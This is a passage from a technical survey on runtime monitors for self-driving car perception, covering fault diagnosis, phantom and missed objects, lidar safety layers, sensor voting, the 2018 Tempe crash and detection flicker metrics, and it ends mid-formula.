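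Sometimes the smallest set of faulty components isn't the only plausible explanation. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* gives the example of an alarm system whose components include D, T, A₁ and A₂. The observations show that D and A₁ can't both be healthy, and that D, T and A₂ can't all be healthy. A fault in D alone would explain the observations, but so would faults in A₁ and T, or in A₁ and A₂. Removing any component from one of these three sets would leave some of the observations unexplained. As before, choosing D assumes that a single fault is more likely than two.

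A factor graph ranks the explanations by probability. For each candidate set of failures, the monitor multiplies the set's prior probability by the probability of each test result given that set, then selects the candidate with the highest product. Suppose each detector in the triangle fails in 1% of cases and the tests follow the Noisy-OR model with the earlier values of 0.9 and 0.02. If only the camera–lidar test fails, the product for "no fault" is about 40 times as high as for a faulty camera, because a faulty camera would probably have made the camera–radar test fail too. The monitor therefore classifies the result as a false alarm, whereas the smallest-set method would identify either the camera or the lidar as faulty, with no basis for choosing between them.

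If both of the camera's comparisons fail, a faulty camera becomes about five times as likely as no fault and about 9,500 times as likely as a simultaneous failure of the lidar and radar. The second ratio would be only about 95 if the lidar and radar always agreed when both failed, and lower still if their failures were correlated. The factor graph therefore greatly underestimates the probability of a joint failure unless its probabilities include shared misses.

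The third method trains a graph neural network to label failure modes directly as active or inactive. The graph has a node for each failure mode and each test result, and connects the nodes that belong to the same test. Each node starts with a few numbers, which give the result for a test and the frequency of activation in the training data for a failure mode. The network repeatedly updates each node's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours, and a final layer then classifies each failure mode.

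### The Apollo simulations

The MIT researchers tested their monitors on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. In 2021, Antonante and colleagues recreated a crash in Taiwan in which a Tesla hit an overturned truck. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 14 of the 20 runs with a truck, and hit it each time. The monitor compared the object lists from the camera, lidar, radar and fusion software, and raised a high-severity alarm when an unmatched object lay in the car's lane. Depending on the conditions, between 92% and 100% of these alarms were correct, and they came about four seconds before impact on average. False alarms were most common in rain, when Apollo sometimes misidentified the wet road as an obstacle.

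The 2022 experiment tested identification more thoroughly. Antonante and colleagues designed ten scenarios, including a hidden pedestrian, a car cutting in and two turkeys walking into the road, and varied the weather and time of day. Their graph had four modules (camera, lidar and radar detectors, and sensor fusion), each with one failure mode and one output. Each output could fail in three ways:

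- It contained a phantom object or missed a real one.
- It misplaced an object by more than 2.5 metres.
- It gave an object the wrong class.

The four outputs form six pairs, and the monitor ran three tests on each pair, one for each type of failure, for a total of 18. The first test compared the number of objects in the two lists, so it couldn't show whether a mismatch came from a phantom object or a missed one. The other two matched nearby objects and compared their positions and classes.

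The researchers collected 1,650 graphs, one every 0.3 seconds, and used 1,320 for training, 165 for validation and 165 for testing. They also included two simple baselines. One attributes a failed test to every failure in its scope, and the other to whichever output ranks lower on a fixed reliability list, from radar at the top to camera at the bottom. The table gives the share of failure modes that each method labelled correctly, and includes the two best neural networks, GraphSAGE and GIN.

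| Method | All failure modes, single graph | Outputs only, single graph | All failure modes, temporal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 93.6% |
| GraphSAGE network | 92.8% | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| GIN network | 91.9% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Reliability list | 92.4% | 94.6% | 90.2% |
| Smallest fault set | 91.1% | 93.7% | 89.3% |
| Blame everything in scope | 84.8% | 89.1% | 83.9% |

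The accuracy figures overstate performance because most failure modes were inactive most of the time. On outputs, the factor graph found 98 of the 146 real failures among 1,980 labels, a recall of 67%. It also raised 17 false alarms, so 85% of the failures it reported were real (its precision). A monitor that never reported a failure would have been 92.6% accurate on the same labels, which is better than the method that blames everything in scope. The factor graph did clearly better than this silent monitor, but it still missed a third of the failures.

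The reliability list needed no training, yet it trailed the factor graph by less than one percentage point overall and beat it at identifying faulty modules, 85.6% to 83.0%. However, the list depends on the designer's judgement about which sensor to trust, and its fixed order can't adapt when fog or glare changes which one is reliable.

Stacking two graphs raised the best precision on outputs from about 90% to 97%, but it made several methods less accurate, including the smallest-fault-set method and both baselines. The theorem that stacking can't reduce diagnosability assumes that tests follow a given model, whereas a real test between two moments can add false alarms.

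The smallest-set method and both baselines were better at detection alone. They correctly determined whether anything was wrong in 89% of the single graphs, compared with 77% for the factor graph, which sometimes misclassified a real failure as a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues therefore recommend a simple rule for detection and the factor graph for identification. A car could slow down after any failed test, then use the factor graph to decide what to do next.

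### How far the guarantees apply to Apollo

The Apollo graph has a diagnosability of 5 if its tests follow the OR model, 3 under Weak-OR and 0 under Weaker-OR. The smallest-set method in the experiment assumed Weaker-OR, so it had no guarantee. Even the limit of 3 covers fewer faults than it suggests, because a missed object in the camera's list counts as one active failure and the resulting failure of the camera module counts as another. Two detectors that share a miss therefore produce four active failures, one more than the guarantee covers. A single camera miss that carries over into the fused list also produces four.

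The position tests did not strictly follow any of the three deterministic models either. The researchers used 2.5 metres both to define a misplaced object and as the threshold for comparing two outputs. If the camera places a car 2.6 metres too far away and the lidar places it 0.5 metres too far, the camera has failed, but the test passes because the outputs differ by only 2.1 metres. If one places the car 1.5 metres too far away and the other 1.5 metres too near, neither has failed, but the test fails because the outputs differ by 3 metres. A threshold of 2.5 metres is also five times the position error that Borg and colleagues allow for pedestrians, so passing this test is weak evidence that an assumption as strict as theirs holds.

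For tests that behave randomly, Antonante and colleagues offer a different guarantee, which limits the average number of mistakes. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*,

expected mistakes ≤ average mistakes on the sample + *N* √(ln(2/*δ*) / (2*n*))

where *N* is the number of failure modes and *n* the number of labelled graphs in the sample. The factor graph made about 1.1 mistakes per test graph. With 16 failure modes, 165 graphs and 95% confidence, the second term adds 1.7, so the bound is about 2.8 mistakes per graph. Reducing the added term to 0.1 would take about 47,000 labelled graphs. A limit on the average also allows rare cases with many mistakes, which may be the dangerous ones.

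The formula assumes independent samples from the conditions in which the car will drive. Graphs recorded 0.3 seconds apart are not independent, and ten designed scenarios cover only a small part of what happens on roads. If neighbouring graphs from one run ended up in both the training and test sets, the test was also easier for the learned methods than a new road would be. Even if all 146 failures in the test set were independent, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

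Both the factor graph and the neural networks need training data with labelled failures. In simulation, the researchers could generate these labels automatically by using the same three tests to compare each output with the true scene. The labels therefore have the same weaknesses as the tests. For example, a list with one phantom and one missed object can be labelled free of both errors because it has the right number of objects. For real drives, people would have to establish the true scene, and they would need many examples of failures that are rare by design.

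An extra scenario with a deer crossing the road shows how the monitor identifies a faulty component when the sensors cover different areas. The radar detected the deer and the camera missed it, so the test comparing them failed and the monitor correctly identified the camera as faulty 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but the lidar missed it too, so no test failed and the monitor reported no fault until the radar detected the deer again. In ten runs with varied light and weather, the first alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, and there were no false alarms. Stopping at the first alarm would have avoided the collision, but a car that resumed driving when the alarm ended could still have hit the deer.

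### Other ways to trace a fault

Han and colleagues, whose spacecraft turns to get a more informative view, criticise diagnostic graphs for relying on redundant sensors, which can be costly. The criticism applies to the Apollo graph, in which every test compares two outputs. But diagnostic graphs can also include tests of a single output, such as the kind of image-quality tests the spacecraft uses. Unlike the spacecraft's method, a diagnostic graph can represent several faults at once.

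Tracing a fault is easier when engineers know which components depend on which. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a system on automated shuttles that uses a graph of these dependencies. When a sensor fails, the localisation and perception software that needs its data also appears faulty, so the system marks that software as "ignore" to single out the sensor as the cause. In one test, the localisation software briefly showed an error before the sensor did, because one of its checks reacted faster than the sensor's check, which averages over a short period. The checks described for this test monitor whether messages arrive at the expected rate, so they can detect a silent sensor but not a detector that sends wrong results at that rate.

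*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) also locates faulty components, using contracts under which each component guarantees certain behaviour as long as its assumptions hold. For example, a planner's contract might guarantee that it waits its turn at an intersection if perception reports the cars already there. When the simulated car misbehaves, tracing back through the contracts shows that perception failed to detect the other cars. Confirming this requires knowing that those cars were present, so the method is better suited to investigating a failure afterwards than to monitoring a car on the road.

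### How much a failure endangers the planned path

After a correct diagnosis, the car still has to decide whether to brake. Detectors often miss parked cars or pedestrians far from the car's path, and stopping for every such failure would make the car unusable. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates how dangerous a detected failure makes the planned path.

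Their method uses the diagnosis to construct alternative scenes that could be the real one. If the radar detects a car that the camera missed, and the diagnosis identifies the camera as faulty, the alternative scenes include that car. Its class may remain uncertain, since the radar measures position and speed but may not distinguish a car from a cyclist. A prediction network then generates many possible futures for the perceived scene and the alternatives, and gives each future a score that rises with the danger of a collision.

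Let *A* be the cost of a future in the perceived scene and *B* the cost in an alternative scene. The relative scenario risk is

*R* = P(*B* > *θ* | *A* ≤ *θ*)

or the probability that the real situation is dangerous when the perceived one looks acceptable. The threshold *θ* adapts to the scene. With a setting of *p* = 0.95, it is the cost that 95% of futures in the perceived scene stay below. A busy intersection where every future carries some danger therefore doesn't set off an alarm merely because the detector has misjudged the speed of a distant cyclist.

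The two costs are related because they concern largely the same scene, but how closely is unknown. The monitor therefore uses copulas, functions that describe how two random quantities depend on each other, to calculate limits on *R* that hold for any form of dependence. Suppose 95% of the perceived futures stay below *θ*, but only 5% of the alternative ones do. Even if that 5% falls entirely within the 95%, it makes up only 5/95 of that group, so *R* is at least 1 − 5/95, or about 95%. The monitor raises an alarm when this lower limit, after an allowance for sampling error, exceeds 90%.

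Antonante and colleagues tested the method on 100 scenarios built from nuPlan, a public collection of driving data, into which they inserted perception failures by hand. The failures led to a collision in 24 of the scenarios. The best version raised an alarm in 22 of these, on average 4.7 seconds before the collision, and in five of the other 76. A more cautious method, which assumes that other road users may steer towards the car, raised an alarm in 23 of the 24 but also in 71 of the other 76. Considering the likely behaviour of other road users therefore removed most of the needless alarms, though one more collision was missed.

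The best version used *p* = 0.99, where the theoretical guarantee gives no information. With 1,000 sampled futures and 90% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is 3.9 percentage points, which added to 99% gives more than 100%. A useful limit at that setting would require about 15,000 samples. The guarantee can apply at *p* = 0.95, but the method then caught 23 of the 24 collisions with a precision of 68% instead of 81%.

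The experiment also didn't test the diagnosis. The researchers created the alternative scenes by adding small random errors to the true scene, for example about 20 centimetres in position, so the risk estimator always received nearly correct alternatives. They left testing the complete chain, from failed comparisons to an alarm, for later work. In practice, the method needs at least one module to perceive the scene correctly and the diagnosis not to identify that module as faulty. In the triangle, if the camera and lidar miss a pedestrian and the monitor identifies the radar as faulty, neither the perceived scene nor the alternatives will contain the pedestrian, and the estimated risk will stay low.

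## Phantom objects and missed objects

A phantom object comes with a position, a size and a class, and a monitor can test each of these against other evidence. If the system reports a car 20 metres ahead, some laser beams should return from about that distance. If the beams all pass through the reported position and hit a wall at 40 metres, no car is there. This free-space check works because a beam must cross empty space to reach whatever it hits. It needs several beams, because a single one could have gone through the car's windows.

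A missed object gives the monitor nothing to test, and as *TRIM* notes, the planner gets no sign that anything is missing. To detect the miss, the monitor first needs a hypothesis that something is at a particular place.

Testing every possible place would cause too many false alarms. Suppose a test gives a false alarm once in a million uses. Applied to 20 reported objects at ten frames a second, it gives a false alarm about every 83 minutes. Applied at the same rate to all 40,000 half-metre squares in an area of 100 by 100 metres, it gives one every 2.5 seconds.

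Monitors therefore need evidence about particular places. Another channel may report an object there, as when the radar in the Apollo simulations detected the deer that the camera missed. The object may have appeared in an earlier frame, so the tracker predicts that it will appear again. Or the raw data may contain returns that don't match any reported object, such as a cluster of lidar points above a supposedly empty road. But the other channel may miss the object too, the tracker can't predict an object that wasn't in any earlier frame, and a cluster of points could be a pedestrian or a cloud of exhaust.

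### Why object counts are not enough

Comparing the number of objects in two lists, as in the Apollo experiment, can't show whether a difference comes from a phantom or a miss, and the two errors can cancel out. *FOMO-3D* (2026), a paper on detecting rare kinds of object, shows a real street scene in which a lidar detector missed an adult and a construction worker and reported a bicycle that did not exist. These three errors change the total by only one, and if the detector had missed only one of the two people, the total would have been correct.

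Matching individual objects prevents errors from cancelling out in the counts. If the camera reports only a pedestrian on the left and the lidar only a cyclist on the right, the counts agree but neither object has a match. The monitor then has two locations to check, though it needs further evidence about each.

### Objects that a sensor could not have detected

Two sensors' object lists can differ without either being wrong. A camera near the front bumper may detect a child beside a parked van while the van blocks the roof lidar's view of the child. A radar may detect a car beyond the lidar's range, or an object may be outside one sensor's field of view. A monitor that treated all of these differences as contradictions would constantly raise false alarms.

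Before counting a non-detection as evidence, the monitor must check that the sensor should have detected the object. This depends on the sensor's field of view, its range for an object of that size, and whether anything blocks the line of sight. If the monitor takes the blocking objects from the object list, a phantom van can lead it to dismiss the lidar's failure to report a real pedestrian as occlusion. Using the raw lidar returns to decide what is visible avoids this particular problem.

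### Existence probabilities in tracking

Many trackers give each track an existence probability, which is the estimated probability that the object is real. Detections raise it and missed detections lower it. *Pedestrian Tracking by Probabilistic Data Association and Correspondence Embeddings* (2019) also includes a survival probability, the chance that an object present in the last frame is still there.

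The effect of a missed detection follows from Bayes' rule. Let *P*_D be the probability that the sensor detects the object if it exists. Leaving survival aside,

new odds of existence = old odds × (1 − *P*_D)

Suppose a tracker assigns a 95% probability to a pedestrian's existence, or odds of 19 to 1, and the detection probability *P*_D is 0.9. Each missed detection divides the odds by ten. The probability falls to about 66% after one miss, 16% after two and 2% after three, so at ten frames a second the tracker could drop the pedestrian's track in 0.3 seconds.

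Missed detections shouldn't lower the odds that a pedestrian exists if the pedestrian has walked behind a bus. *The Integrated Probabilistic Data Association Filter Adapted to Lie Groups* (2021) sets the detection probability, *P*_D, to zero when a target is outside the sensor's field of view, and the same value suits a fully hidden pedestrian. Each missed detection then multiplies the odds by one, which leaves them unchanged. The calculation also goes wrong if the network can't recognise a pedestrian in plain view, because the misses are then not independent.

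Each detection multiplies the odds that an object exists by how much more likely the detection is to come from a real object than from clutter, the false detections a sensor produces. *Controlled Tracking in Urban Terrain* (2018) uses the density of clutter around each track to calculate this factor. If a possible object starts with odds of 1 to 100 and each detection multiplies them by 20, the probability that it exists rises to 17%, 80% and then 99% over three detections. This filters out phantoms that appear in a single frame, but a phantom that stays in one place for three frames gets the same probability as a real object.

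Schäfer, Alrifaee and Hashemi (2025), in *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure*, calculate a score instead. It is a weighted sum of six factors:

- the age of the track
- the share of frames in which it had a matching detection
- the stability of the box's proportions
- the stability of its volume
- the stability of the object's velocity
- the stability of its rate of turn

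The researchers set the values by hand and did not optimise them, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of such objects are real. A steady phantom would also score well on every factor. *Extended Existence Probability Using Digital Maps for Object Verification* (2020) adds outside evidence by checking tracked objects against a digital map.

Keeping an undetected object longer helps a tracker avoid losing real objects, but it also makes phantoms last longer. In the stopped-car scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, the tracker drops a car after nine consecutive missed detections. At ten frames a second, it can keep a real car through a detection gap of almost a second, but it can also keep a car on the list for almost a second after it has gone. A longer wait does not help with an object that the detector has never found, because that object has no track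 and therefore no existence probability.

### From raw lidar points to the object list

Raw returns can reveal an object that no detector has reported. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses them in a monitor with a mathematical guarantee. The paper surveys four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In each, the automated system either failed to detect an obstacle or disregarded it.

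The design has two layers. The mission layer is ordinary driving software, in this case Apollo. The safety layer searches the lidar points for obstacles with Depth Clustering, a geometric algorithm that uses no neural network. The safety layer brakes if it finds an obstacle that the mission layer's obstacle list doesn't cover and that the car could hit before stopping.

The safety layer has an easier task than a full detector because it only has to determine where the car can't go, not what each obstacle is. Like the lidar check by Buerkle and colleagues, it can tolerate an obstacle that appears closer than it is. It can also ignore anything completely hidden behind a detected obstacle, because the car would hit that obstacle first. This last simplification only works for stationary objects, since a hidden object that moves, such as a child behind a parked van, can enter the car's path.

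Depth Clustering compares neighbouring lidar points in a vertical column, starting with the lowest, which it assumes is on the ground. On a flat road, the line from one point to the next is roughly level. When the beams reach the back of a car, the line turns upwards, and a change of more than 10 degrees marks an obstacle. If two beams hit a vertical surface, detection is certain, because the line turns from 0 to 90 degrees over two steps and at least one step must turn it by 45 degrees or more. If only one beam hits, detection depends on the height and distance of that point.

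From this geometry, Bansal and colleagues calculate how tall an obstacle must be for guaranteed detection at each distance. Because beams spread out, the required height increases with distance. Given the tallest obstacle that regulations would allow a car to overlook, this yields a distance *D* within which the car must be able to stop. With a maximum deceleration *a* and a computing delay *L*, the highest safe speed is

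*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

(The paper's printed formula has the last term inside the root, but its derivation gives this version.)

For the simulated car, with a braking deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and an obstacle 75 centimetres high, the limit is 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. At that speed the car needs about 21 metres to stop, although the lidar has a range of 100 metres in clear air. The calculation allows 0.01 seconds for computing, but the measured worst-case times of the safety layer's two programs add up to about 0.05 seconds, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 metres per second.

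### Conditions and results

The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car. It also depends on several conditions about the lidar:

- Every beam that hits something solid within range must produce a return. Fog, rain, dust and very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces can prevent this.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it. At 75 metres, this means about 17 centimetres for the lidar used in Waymo's public dataset.
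- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. With the same lidar, this excludes anything closer than 6.7 metres, so the car needs additional sensors for that area.

Bad weather reduces the safe speed. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. For the simulated lidar, haze would reduce the range to 10 metres and the maximum safe speed to about 44 kilometres per hour. Dense fog would reduce the range to 1 metre, less than the 3.9 metres to the nearest ground return, so there would be no guarantee at any speed.

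*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, tests the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. Of 93,030 labelled objects beyond the minimum distance, 7,565 posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison with the labels counted 7,402 of these as detected and 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected these 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the labelled box was too large or in the wrong place, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into several boxes.

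If the 7,565 cases were independent, finding no misses would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate was below about 1 in 2,500. Successive frames show the same objects, so the evidence is weaker. The test also allowed the algorithm to overestimate a distance by 10 centimetres plus 5% of the true value, which is 1.1 metres for an object 20 metres away. A detection by this standard confirms that an object exists, but not that its estimated position is accurate to within the 50 centimetres that Borg and colleagues assumed.

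The simulations for Perception Simplex test whether the car stops. In 2,400 runs, it approached a stationary vehicle from various speeds and distances. It was either under Apollo's control alone, braking from the start, or running with the safety layer active and the vehicle deleted from Apollo's list. Some crashes were unavoidable. At 15 metres per second, for example, the car needs 15 metres to stop, so it can't avoid a vehicle 10 metres away. The safety layer did as well as immediate braking below the calculated speed limit, but had more collisions above it.

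The guarantee applies only to missed objects. The analysis doesn't cover the steps of Depth Clustering that remove false detections, so it gives no upper bound on how often the safety layer brakes for objects that aren't there.

### Reflections in glass

Unexplained lidar returns can also show objects that are not there. A laser pulse may bounce off a window, hit a pedestrian and return by the same route. The lidar calculates the distance as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it places a "ghost" pedestrian behind the glass. The returns are real, so a check that only looks for lidar points at the reported position will accept the ghost. If the ghost appeared in the car's path, a safety layer based on raw returns could brake for it.

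A stationary scanner with a view in all directions can find ghosts by comparing them with the real objects they mirror. Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost-FWL*, point out that a car's lidar often covers only 80 to 120 degrees, so the real object may be out of view. An ordinary lidar keeps only the strongest peaks in the returning light, but theirs records how the light's strength changes over time, in steps of about a nanosecond. A neural network classifies each peak as an object, glass, a ghost or noise, and the system deletes the ghosts before object detection.

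With ordinary processing, which kept the three strongest peaks, an object detector mistook 67.9% of the ghost reflections for pedestrians. With the new filter, it mistook 1.34%. The filter recognised only about 75% of ghost peaks in a separate test, so the points it missed were probably too few in most ghosts for the detector to detect a pedestrian.

The detection test used just 102 frames from four places, three of them indoors. It counted phantoms only, so it doesn't show whether deleting points also caused the detector to miss real people. The filter processes about 2.4 full frames a second, which is too slow for driving.

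### The cost of braking for nothing

When a monitor can't settle whether an object is real, the car has to decide whether to brake. Let *p* be the probability that the object exists, *B* the cost of braking for nothing and *M* the cost of failing to brake for a real object. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B* and continuing has an expected cost of *pM*, so braking is better when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

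If a collision would be 100 times as bad as needless braking, the car should brake when *p* is above about 1%. Needless braking is more dangerous with a lorry close behind, and if the ratio falls to 10, the threshold rises to about 9%. The dispute over whether phantoms are a comfort problem or potentially fatal is therefore partly about traffic conditions, and no fixed threshold will suit all of them.

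*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) measured how a cautious monitor affects driving. In a simulator, the researchers placed a real but harmless stationary obstacle in the lane next to the car's and made the driving software miss it. Without a monitor, the car completed all ten runs. With Perception Simplex, which had no lane information, it completed one, because the monitor kept stopping the car. No run ended in a collision. The researchers counted any full stop as the end of a run, which exaggerates how much the monitor disrupts driving, since a real car could start again.

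The researchers' new version of the monitor takes lane positions from the driving software. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane and only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, which raised the number of completed runs to seven. The monitor now depends on a neural network's lane detection. In the experiment, the same network detects both lanes and obstacles, so an unusual scene could disrupt both, although the researchers treat the two as independent because neither uses the other's output. If the network misplaced the lane boundary and also missed the obstacle, the monitor might not brake for it.

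The safety layer can pass the missed obstacle to the planner, which can then change lanes, instead of braking the car itself. In a separate simulation of this approach, the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

### How many channels must agree

Designers of a system with several channels also have to decide how many must report an object before the car responds. Suppose each channel misses 1 in 1,000 real obstacles and reports a phantom on 1 in 1,000 clear stretches of road, and all errors are independent.

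| The car responds if | Missed per million real obstacles | Phantoms per million clear stretches |
|---|---|---|
| either of two channels reports an object | 1 | 1,999 |
| both of two channels report it | 1,999 | 1 |
| any of three channels reports it | 0.001 | 2,997 |
| at least two of three report it | 3 | 3 |
| all three report it | 2,997 | 0.001 |

Requiring channels to agree on an object's position rejects even more phantoms, because independent channels rarely report a phantom in the same place. But if two channels miss the same pedestrian, their outputs agree without having to match on a position.

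*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) shows that if each subsystem makes a dangerous error with probability at most *p*, a two-out-of-three majority does so with probability at most 3*cp*². The 3 counts the possible pairs of subsystems, and *c* is the largest factor by which a pair's errors can coincide more often than independence predicts. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.1, two channels shared 101 misses per million instead of one, so *c* is 101. This raises the limit from 3 misses per million to 303, about a third of the rate for a single channel.

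BMW uses a form of this rule in its Personal Pilot L3, a system that drives the car in certain conditions. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), one channel combines all the sensors for normal driving, while other channels each calculate safety constraints from a single type of sensor. The car switches to a safe fallback path if it violates the constraints from at least two of these other channels. Two channels can therefore trigger the fallback even if one classifies an object as a van and the other as a lorry, because they only need to match on whether the situation is dangerous. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several designs and finds that a single safety channel is sensitive to false alarms and that adding a second reduces this sensitivity.

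Some vehicles have too few sensors for a vote. In *HALO*, Harder, Kulkarni and Behl (2025) rejected voting for most systems on their autonomous racing car for this reason, and the competition's rules did not allow them to add more sensors. Their software switches to a more reliable source when it detects a fault, or stops the car if necessary.

A vote among neural networks can also fail when all of them encounter something absent from their training data. *Connected Dependability Cage* therefore adds a fallback path that uses simpler, non-AI algorithms. But if only that path reports an obstacle, a majority rule will reject the report. Letting the fallback path overrule the networks would catch the obstacle, but it would also cause braking for every phantom that the simpler algorithms report.

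## Flicker and other inconsistencies over time

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system kept changing its classification of her.

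| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
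| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement partly from its earlier positions. Whenever its classification of her changed, it stopped using those positions, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted movement typical of that class, such as a vehicle following its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

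The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back braking for a second, a delay Uber had added because of concerns about false alarms. The human operator was looking down until about a second before the crash.

A check for class changes could have raised an alarm much earlier. The object's class had changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car was still about 80 metres away. The car could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within the software's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. Whether such an alarm would be usable depends on how often harmless objects also change class, which the accident data don't show. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

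### Matching detections between frames

A monitor has to match detections of the same object across frames before it can check whether the object's class has changed. It usually does this by comparing their bounding boxes using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

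Matching boxes by their overlap works only if frames follow one another quickly. Suppose a car 4.5 metres long crosses the camera's view at 10 metres per second. At ten frames a second it moves 1 metre between frames, so its two boxes overlap for 3.5 of the 5.5 metres they cover together, an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.64. At two frames a second it moves 5 metres, and the boxes no longer overlap.

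When there are several objects, a simple method pairs the two boxes that overlap most, then repeats this with the remaining boxes. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the set of pairs with the largest total overlap. With either method, the monitor rejects pairs whose overlap is below a minimum, often 0.5.

The matching rule also affects which inconsistency the monitor records. If the rule matches only boxes of the same class, the monitor records a pedestrian whose label changes to "bicycle" as one object vanishing and another appearing. A large jump in position has the same effect. Two monitors with different matching rules can therefore report different amounts of flicker for the same video.

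### How much detectors flicker

Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, measured how consistently a detector finds the same objects in neighbouring frames. For each pair of frames, they calculate

consistency = 1 − (objects detected in only one of the frames) / (objects present in both)

If two people are in both frames and the detector misses one of them only in the second, the consistency is 50%. Averaged over whole videos, the consistency of four widely used detectors on public tracking videos ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%. At 30 frames a second, even 97.1% means that an average object switches between detected and missed nearly once a second.

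This measure needs labels that identify each person throughout the video, so it can be used in development but not on the road. It also differs from accuracy, since a detector that never finds anything never changes its output and so scores 100%. Brightening the images raised consistency by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points but slightly reduced the accuracy of three of the four detectors. Compressing and sharpening them improved accuracy and raised consistency by up to 5.1 points.

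A high average consistency can also hide the errors that matter most to a safety argument. Suppose two detectors each miss a car in 10 of 100 frames. One misses it in ten separate frames, which gives 20 switches and a consistency of about 80%. The other misses it in ten consecutive frames, which gives two switches and a consistency of 98%. The second detector scores higher, but its gap is long enough for the tracker in the earlier stopped-car scenario to drop the car. *Following the Flow* (2026), a paper on detecting small objects, reports each target's longest run of consecutive misses, which developers can compare directly with a limit on such runs.

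Some networks label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measures their flicker in drone video as the share of pixels that change label between frames, and finds 16% to 29% for three methods. Some of the flicker comes from the camera's movement, because the same pixel shows a different place in the next frame. For one method, correcting for this movement reduced the average over five scenes only from 30% to 26%, so most of the changes had another cause.

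### Model assertions

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, propose short programs that check a network's inputs and outputs for signs of an error, without using labels. They point to the Tempe crash as an example of the problem. For consistency over time, a developer supplies three things:

- An identifier, which determines which outputs belong to the same object. For traffic video, this can come from matching boxes between frames.
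- A list of attributes that should stay the same for that object, such as its class.
- A minimum duration *T*. An object should not appear or disappear for less than *T* seconds.

The software generates the checks from these. By default, it allows an object one transition within *T* seconds, so a car may appear, but it may not appear, vanish and appear again. The software can also propose corrections, such as replacing an unusual class with the object's most common one.

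Kang and colleagues tested the rules on video of a street at night, using a detector trained on still photographs. They inspected 50 random alarms for each rule and found that 96% of the "flicker" alarms and 88% of the "appear" alarms pointed to real detector errors. The rest came from mistakes in matching the boxes. Some of the errors had confidence scores in the top 6% of all boxes, so a monitor that flagged only low-confidence boxes would have missed them. The researchers also used automatically corrected labels to retrain the detector on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had set off the flicker rule. Its score on a standard accuracy measure rose from 34.4 to 49.9.

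These precision figures measure how often an alarm was right, but not how many errors the rules missed. Disappearances that last longer than *T* can go undetected. With *T* set to 1 second and ten frames a second, a car that disappears for five frames breaks the rule when it returns. A car that disappears for fourteen frames, long enough to cause a crash in the stopped-car scenario, doesn't break it, because the disappearance and return are 1.4 seconds apart.

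Raising *T* to 2 seconds would cover the longer gap, but the alarm would still come only when the car reappeared. The change would also cause false alarms about real pedestrians who are visible for a second and a half between two parked vans.

### Temporal logics for perception

Developers can write model assertions as ordinary code or in a temporal logic, a formal language for such rules. A general program can check any rule written in the logic. Older temporal logics describe a fixed number of signals, such as a car's speed and steering angle, but the number of detected objects varies from frame to frame.

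Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, can refer to every object in a frame and compare it with objects in other frames. Spatio-temporal Quality Logic (STQL) extends TQTL to cover the positions, areas and overlaps of bounding boxes.

Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a monitor that checks STQL rules during operation. One of their rules, in simplified notation, is

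∀*a* in this frame: (P(*a*) > 0.8 ∧ *a* is away from the edges) ⇒ ∃*b* in the previous frame: (*b* = *a* ∧ P(*b*) > 0.7)

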